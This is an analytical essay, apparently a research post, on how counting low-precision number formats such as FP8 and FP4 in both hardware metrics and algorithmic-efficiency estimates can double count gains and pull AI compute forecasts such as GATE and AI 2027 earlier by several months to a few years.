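| Quarter | With the GB300's 4-bit peak | With its 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 (no GB300 sales) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1.91 |

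The correction lowers annual growth over the three years from 49% to about 40% and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to about 2 years. Corrected growth also stops in the last quarter of 2025. The lower rate is still within Epoch AI's uncertainty interval of 36% to 66%, but unlike random error, the error being corrected always raises the trend.

These figures use Epoch AI's rounded table and correct only the GB300. Epoch AI groups many other chips into one category, which made up 15% of spending in the last quarter. Some of those chips may also have a higher product in a short format, but the table does not list them separately.

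Both using the GB300's 16-bit peak and leaving out the v6e and Trainium2 lowers growth to about 30% a year. This is close to the slower fixed-format trends, such as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for FP32. The match may be a coincidence, because the periods, chips and weights all differ, but the 49% is only weak evidence that hardware progress has accelerated.

Some developers can benefit from the GB300's higher TPP. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training on a GB300 triples peak throughput, and TPP includes a factor of 1.5 of that gain. TPP therefore removes only part of the precision gain. If a forecaster multiplies the TPP series by a time-based estimate of algorithmic progress that already includes the move to 4-bit training, the result double-counts a factor of up to 1.5 for each GB300. A series based on each chip's throughput in its lowest-precision format would double-count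 a factor of up to 3.

### What a bit is worth

TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. These weights are a convention, and they fit data movement better than they fit arithmetic or training. If data movement were the only limit on speed, halving the bit width would double the operations per second, and TPP would be the same in every format.

The size of a multiplier circuit scales roughly with the square of the mantissa length, so it shrinks faster than the bit width. A BF16 multiplier needs 64 elementary products, an FP8 multiplier with 3 stored mantissa bits needs 16, and an FP4 multiplier with one stored bit needs 4. Each halving of the bit width therefore makes the multiplier about four times smaller. The rest of the arithmetic unit shrinks less, so speed usually only about doubles. The exact gain depends on how designers divide up the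 chip. For the GB300, NVIDIA chose to make FP4 three times as fast as FP8.

TPP also gives equal weight to formats with the same number of bits, even when one needs more circuitry than the other. FP16 has a longer mantissa than BF16, so its multiplier needs 121 elementary products, nearly twice as many as a BF16 multiplier.

Short formats are worth more for training than their bit length suggests. The estimates of *q* in the previous section make an FP8 operation worth about 0.91 of a BF16 operation in one example, and an NVFP4 operation worth between 0.63 and 0.88. The possible weights for one operation, relative to BF16, differ widely:

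| Basis for the weight | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of operations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value for training | 1 | About 0.91 | About 0.63 to 0.88 |
| Bits, as in TPP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Multiplier size | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Weighting the GB300's peaks by multiplier size gives 2,500 in BF16, 1,250 in FP8 and about 940 in FP4. BF16 would then have the highest weighted peak, and the GB300 would look no faster than the GB200. With weights based on value for training, FP4 has the highest weighted peak, and most of the precision gain counts as hardware progress. The 4-bit gain in Epoch AI's series therefore depends on both the choice of weights and the rule of taking the highest weighted peak.

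TPP also uses different units from the operation counts in effective compute. A run of 10²⁴ operations in BF16 involves 1.6 × 10²⁵ bit-operations, while the same number in FP8 involves half as many. Multiplying growth in TPP by an operation-based estimate of algorithmic efficiency leaves out the speed-up from changing format on the same chip. If a developer moves an H100 from BF16 to FP8, TPP does not change, even though the chip performs more operations per second.

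### Fixed formats and H100 equivalents

A fixed-format series avoids the highest-product problem by using the same format for every chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses Epoch AI data to show peak FP32 performance per dollar. It notes that AI training typically uses lower precision, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows. A series like this suits a time-based estimate of algorithmic progress, but chip makers may improve the chosen format much less than others. By NVIDIA's figures, the GB200 is only about 19% faster than the H100 at ordinary FP32 (80 versus 67 trillion operations per second), but 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit.

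Chip makers can also sharply reduce performance in one format from one chip to the next. A rack of GB200s can perform 720,000 trillion INT8 operations per second, but a rack of GB300s can perform only 24,000 trillion. A series that tracked only INT8 would show a 30-fold fall in speed between the two chips, even though FP8 performance stayed the same.

Epoch AI measures the total computing power of chips sold in another unit, the H100 equivalent. *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput, in FP8 or INT8, divided by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 8 bits, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used for running models and for training at major AI companies.

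You et al. use each chip's highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more. For a chip without fast 8-bit circuits, this is generally its 16-bit rating. The measure therefore uses 8-bit ratings throughout for recent chips, but including older chips introduces one change of format, from 16-bit to 8-bit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so they assume its 8-bit speed is about twice its 16-bit speed.

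The table compares the three measures, with the H100 set to 1 in each. It includes NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip.

| Chip | Fixed 16-bit format | H100 equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Epoch AI says the choice between 8-bit operations and TPP usually doesn't matter, because peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. This is true of the A100 and GB200. The V100 has no 8-bit tensor cores, so progress from the V100 to the H100 is 15.8-fold in H100 equivalents and 7.9-fold by the other two measures. Of the three measures, only TPP includes the GB300's extra 4-bit speed.

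The difference is large enough to affect estimates of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's spending figures and the implied price above, customers bought about 1.5 million GB300s in 2025. Each counts as 2.5 H100s by 8-bit operations and 3.8 by TPP, so using TPP would add nearly 2 million H100 equivalents to the total.

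Rubin will cause a larger discrepancy because NVIDIA increased 8-bit speed much more than 16-bit speed. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, but only 64,000 at 16 bits. Recalculating a TPP series at 16 bits would therefore lower Rubin's performance per dollar by more than half, compared with a third for the GB300.

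## Effective-compute forecasts and the size of the error

None of the four forecasts discussed here clearly counts the precision gain twice. Two seem to leave most of it out, and the other two define compute without naming a number format. Forecasters can still double count the gain when they update such a model with newer hardware data. For a move from 16 to 4 bits, double counting would make the date in a typical forecast about a year earlier.

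### Where four forecasts put precision

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI systems do a larger share of the work. It multiplies hardware efficiency, in operations per year per dollar, by software efficiency, in effective operations per actual operation.

Epoch AI uses the H100 to set the starting level of hardware efficiency. It puts the chip's speed at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and its price at $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another. It then rounds the resulting efficiency to 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar. Epoch AI doesn't specify the number format for the speed, but 10¹⁵ is close to the H100's 16-bit peak and about half its FP8 peak.

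*GATE* starts its simulation with hardware efficiency growing at 27.5% a year and software efficiency at 70%. Compounded continuously, these rates double hardware efficiency about every 2.5 years and software efficiency about every year. The hardware rate is close to the fixed-format trends described earlier. The software rate fits the three operation-based studies that Epoch AI cites, in which the operations needed for a given result halve every 9 to 16 months. Epoch AI's older interactive model has a separate allowance for gains such as shorter formats, but *GATE* has none, so its initial growth rates probably exclude the precision gain.

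The model's limit on hardware progress depends on precision. Epoch AI starts from an estimated physical limit of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. If electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, or roughly 10²⁴ operations. Spreading the chip's cost over ten years gives a ceiling of 10²³ operations per year per dollar. Using the paper's 16-bit limit of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule would lower this ceiling about 16-fold. If the starting level is a 16-bit figure, the model combines it with a 4-bit ceiling.

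This has little effect at first. In the model, the hardware growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. After a tenfold improvement, growth is at 80% of its unconstrained rate with the 4-bit ceiling and would be at 74% with the 16-bit one. Epoch AI lets users raise or lower the ceiling by a factor of 100.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) specifies that operations are 16-bit unless he says otherwise. He expects performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and performance per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold a year. His price comparisons keep the number format fixed. For example, the B200 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed at 1.3 times the price, a 1.9-fold gain in performance per dollar over about 20 months.

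Dean measures the world's stock of chips in H100 equivalents, which he defines by TPP, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations. He expected Rubin to be 6 times as fast as the H100 in 16 bits. By NVIDIA's later specification, it is 4.0 times as fast in 16 bits and has 8.8 times the TPP, so his forecast was too high for 16-bit performance and too low for TPP. If Rubin has 2.4 times the H100's chip area, as he estimated, performance per area grew over three years by 19% a year in 16 bits and 54% a year in TPP, neither of which is close to his 35%.

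Dean also projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations by early 2027, and notes that this would be 4 × 10²⁸ in FP8. He uses the 16-bit figure to compare the run with GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and gets a 1,000-fold increase. The FP8 figure would have given a 2,000-fold increase, which counts the nominal precision gain once. NVIDIA's measured speed-up of 1.33 suggests that the same chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations in FP8, not 4 × 10²⁸.

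The algorithmic side of AI 2027's updated timelines comes from *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes by the forecaster Eli Lifland. He estimates that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about 6.3-fold. Most of his evidence on software is based on operation counts. For example, he notes that DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, beat it on several benchmarks with about a sixth of the operations, which implies a gain of more than 2.8-fold a year. The operation count excludes any time DeepSeek saved by training in FP8.

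One item on Lifland's list, the falling price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, does include precision gains. That price has fallen at a median rate of 40-fold a year. If price is proportional to the number of parameters, and developers increase parameters and training text together, the operations needed for training fall with the square of the price, or 1,600-fold a year. The squaring would also turn a twofold saving from shorter numbers into a fourfold gain in training efficiency. Lifland rejects the 1,600-fold figure as far too high, but for other reasons, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Price data therefore have little influence on his estimate.

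His 6.3 depends more on judgement than on any single measurement. He combines the evidence into a rate of about 4, then raises its logarithm by a third (4 × 4^(1/3) ≈ 6.3) to allow for improvements that help larger models more. Multiplying this rate by Dean's 16-bit operations leaves out most of the precision gain.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is an ancestor of *GATE*. Open Philanthropy, which published it, defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, and counts all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute. The definition doesn't specify a number format, so FP8 training counts as more physical compute if physical compute is measured in operations, but as better software if it is measured in hours on a given chip.

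*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* later updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures for training compute and algorithmic progress. Growth in effective compute rose from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Both sets of figures count operations, so this version should include the precision gain once, to the extent that shorter number formats let developers perform more operations.

The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which projects training compute, software efficiency and the automation of AI research together. The model's overview gives no number format for compute, so the model does not clearly fit any of the four combinations.

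| Forecast | Hardware or compute measure | Algorithmic estimate | Allowance for precision | Where the gain goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Operations per dollar, format not stated | Operation-based | Only in the 4-bit ceiling | Probably omitted from initial growth |
| AI 2027 (Dean) | 16-bit operations, with TPP for chip stocks | Mostly operation-based | FP8 restatement of one run | Mostly omitted |
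| AI Futures Model | Training compute, no format in the overview | Software efficiency | None in the overview | Unclear |
| Davidson's model | Physical compute, no format in the definition | Effective compute per unit of physical compute | None in the definition | Depends on the unit |

### How the target changes the error

Whether a double count moves a forecast's dates depends on how the forecaster sets the effective compute requirement for advanced AI. Davidson's model and *GATE* set this requirement independently of recent progress, partly by comparison with the human brain, so overestimating growth makes them reach it too early.

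According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess was that AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of it. A fourfold overestimate of effective compute would cover about 15% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so with a gap of 10,000, the same overestimate would lead the model to automate an extra 15% of the remaining tasks. The error might then grow, because automation raises output, which pays for more chips.

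The AI Futures Project sets its target by extrapolating a benchmark trend in the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This makes the forecast less sensitive to a consistent error. Suppose effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and the trend implies that a milestone is three years away, or 1,000-fold more effective compute. A forecaster who double counts precision might put growth at 13.2-fold a year, both in the past and in the future. They would estimate that the milestone needs 13.2³, or about 2,300-fold, more effective compute, but would still place it three years away.

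The two errors no longer cancel if the forecaster corrects only one of them. If the forecaster sets the target using the double-counted growth rate of 13.2-fold a year but projects future growth at the correct 10-fold, the forecast puts the milestone 3.36 years away, which is about four months too late.

### A five-year projection

The following projection uses a target that does not depend on past growth. It assumes that price-performance in a fixed format doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Epoch AI found for FP32 in 2023, and that algorithmic efficiency, measured in operations, triples each year. It also assumes that spending stays constant and that developers move from 16-bit to 4-bit training over five years.

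Without any precision gain, effective compute grows by

2^(5/2.1) × 3⁵ = 5.2 × 243 ≈ 1,270

The nominal gain from 16 to 4 bits is a factor of 4, but NVIDIA's measured speed-up for its 4-bit format was only 1.59. The table shows how far each method would shift the date at which effective compute reaches a given level, assuming the true gain is 1.59.

| Treatment of precision | Factor | Growth over five years | Error in the date |
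|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 1 | 1,270 | 4 months late |
| Realised gain, counted once | 1.59 | 2,000 | None |
| Nominal gain, counted once | 4 | 5,060 | 8 months early |
| Nominal gain in hardware, realised gain in algorithms | 6.36 | 8,050 | 12 months early |
| Nominal gain, counted twice | 16 | 20,300 | 19 months early |

The fourth row shows the most likely form of double counting, because a time-based estimate includes only the speed-up developers got in practice. The last row applies only if both trends include the full factor of 4, which might happen if a forecaster adjusted an algorithmic estimate using peak speeds instead of measured ones.

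Omitting precision gives a more accurate date than counting the nominal gain once. This result depends on the estimated gain of 1.59, which ignores any loss of quality. If 4-bit training needs enough extra operations to cancel its speed-up, as in the most pessimistic earlier estimate, the true gain is about 1 and the first row is correct. Counting the nominal gain twice would then make the forecast almost two years too early.

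The projection also holds utilisation constant. Epoch AI finds that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) in the 22 models for which it had estimates. It leaves utilisation out of its breakdown of growth in training compute because both the trend and the sample are small. Over five years, growth at that rate would add a factor of 1.6, about as much as the realised precision gain.

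### Converting a factor into months

The shift in a forecast date, in years, is

ln(error) / ln(annual growth)

In the projection, effective compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/2.1) × 3, or about 4.17, each year. A factor of 4 therefore shifts the projection by ln 4 / ln 4.17 ≈ 0.97 years. The shift is smaller if effective compute grows faster.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Including this growth in spending raises the projected growth rate to 14.6-fold a year and cuts the shift sharply, to about six months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a rate of about 10-fold a year for recent growth in effective training compute, which gives a shift of about seven months.

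| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Shift from a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2.5× | 18 months |
| *GATE*'s initial hardware and software rates, constant spending | 2.7× | 17 months |
| The projection above | 4.2× | 12 months |
| The projection with algorithms improving 6.3-fold a year | 8.8× | 8 months |
| Forethought's recent rate | 10× | 7 months |
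| Updated inputs for Davidson's model | 12× | 7 months |
| The projection with spending rising 3.5-fold a year | 14.6× | 6 months |
| Lifland's rates for compute and software | 28× | 5 months |

The error could matter more later, because few forecasters expect spending to keep rising at recent rates. Lifland expects growth in training compute to slow from 4.5-fold a year to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031. If algorithmic efficiency then triples each year, a fourfold error would equal about 11 months of growth in effective compute.

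### Extrapolating past 4 bits

If a forecast counts the gain from moving to 4 bits twice, its estimate of effective compute is too high by a constant factor of 4 once developers have moved, and it predicts each later level of effective compute about a year too early. The error keeps growing if the forecaster converts the gain into an annual growth rate and extrapolates it.

A fourfold gain over five years is about 1.32-fold a year. At that rate, the last two halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would take another five years.

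Suppose a forecaster includes the extra precision gain of 1.32-fold a year in both the hardware and the algorithmic trend and extrapolates both. Effective compute then grows about 7.3-fold a year and reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 3.5 years. With only the realised gain, a total of 1.59-fold spread over the first five years, reaching that level takes 4.5 years. For a 10-million-fold increase, the extrapolation gives 8.1 years and the realised gain gives 11.0, so the error grows from one year to almost three. After 8.1 years, the extrapolation also implies arithmetic with 1.7 bits per number.

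Even when the 1.32 is counted only once, in the hardware trend, extrapolating it gives 9.4 years for the 10-million-fold increase, which is still about a year and a half too early. A long forecast therefore needs to treat the precision gain as a limited step, separate from the fixed-format trend. The ceiling in *GATE* helps by gradually slowing hardware progress, but it doesn't distinguish the limit on shortening number formats from other physical limits.

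Past trends may also become less reliable for reasons other than precision. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that operations per second are becoming an inconsistent unit as chips diverge in number formats, memory and basic design, and that future hardware gains are increasingly unlikely to follow historical trends.

### Small beside other errors, but not random

There is a good case for treating precision as a minor correction, because existing estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than the error from double counting. Over five years, an extra factor of 4 is equivalent to mistaking progress of 3-fold a year for 4-fold. In Lifland's notes, most general measures of efficiency are 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, and measures for mathematics and coding are above 10-fold. Using his overall rate of 6.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold changes a five-year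 projection by a factor of about 100. Ho and colleagues' 90% interval for language models is wider still, at 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Other modelling choices move forecast dates by more than a year. The AI Futures Project says its new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because the group changed how it models the automation of AI research. Lifland then moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Someone who already adds a year and a half for unknown mistakes may reasonably not worry about a known error of five to twelve months.

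Double counting always makes growth look faster, so wide uncertainty does not cancel the bias, and averaging forecasts that share the error does not remove it. The error is also easier to fix than most uncertainties, since the forecaster only has to check which formats and units the two trends use.

Precision matters more in estimating how much progress comes from hardware and how much from software. In the five-year projection, counting the nominal gain once gives a total of 5,060 whether the forecaster assigns it to hardware or software. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 36% of that growth if the gain counts as hardware and 19% if it counts as software. With the realised gain of 1.59, the range narrows to 28% to 22%. Shares of 36% and 19% would lead a reader to noticeably different conclusions about how far restrictions on chips could slow AI progress, or how far progress could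 continue without new chips.

In *GATE*, counting a precision gain as software rather than hardware can also change the total effective compute, because better software improves every chip in use while better hardware improves only new purchases. Suppose a company owns 100 units of computing power, loses 30 to depreciation over a year and buys 50, leaving it with 120. If FP8 training makes chips 1.33 times as productive, counting the gain as software raises all 120 units to the equivalent of 160. Counting it as hardware raises only the 50 new units, for a total of 137.

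The correct figure depends on which chips the company already owns. If it has H100s, it gains as soon as the developer changes the training program, so 160 is correct. If it owns A100s, which lack FP8 circuits, and buys H100s, 137 is correct. The model also assumes that improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises, and that this happens faster for software than for hardware. Other things equal, each doubling of efficiency lowers later growth by about 20% for software and 5% for hardware. Putting the precision gain in the wrong term can therefore distort later growth even when the model counts it only once.
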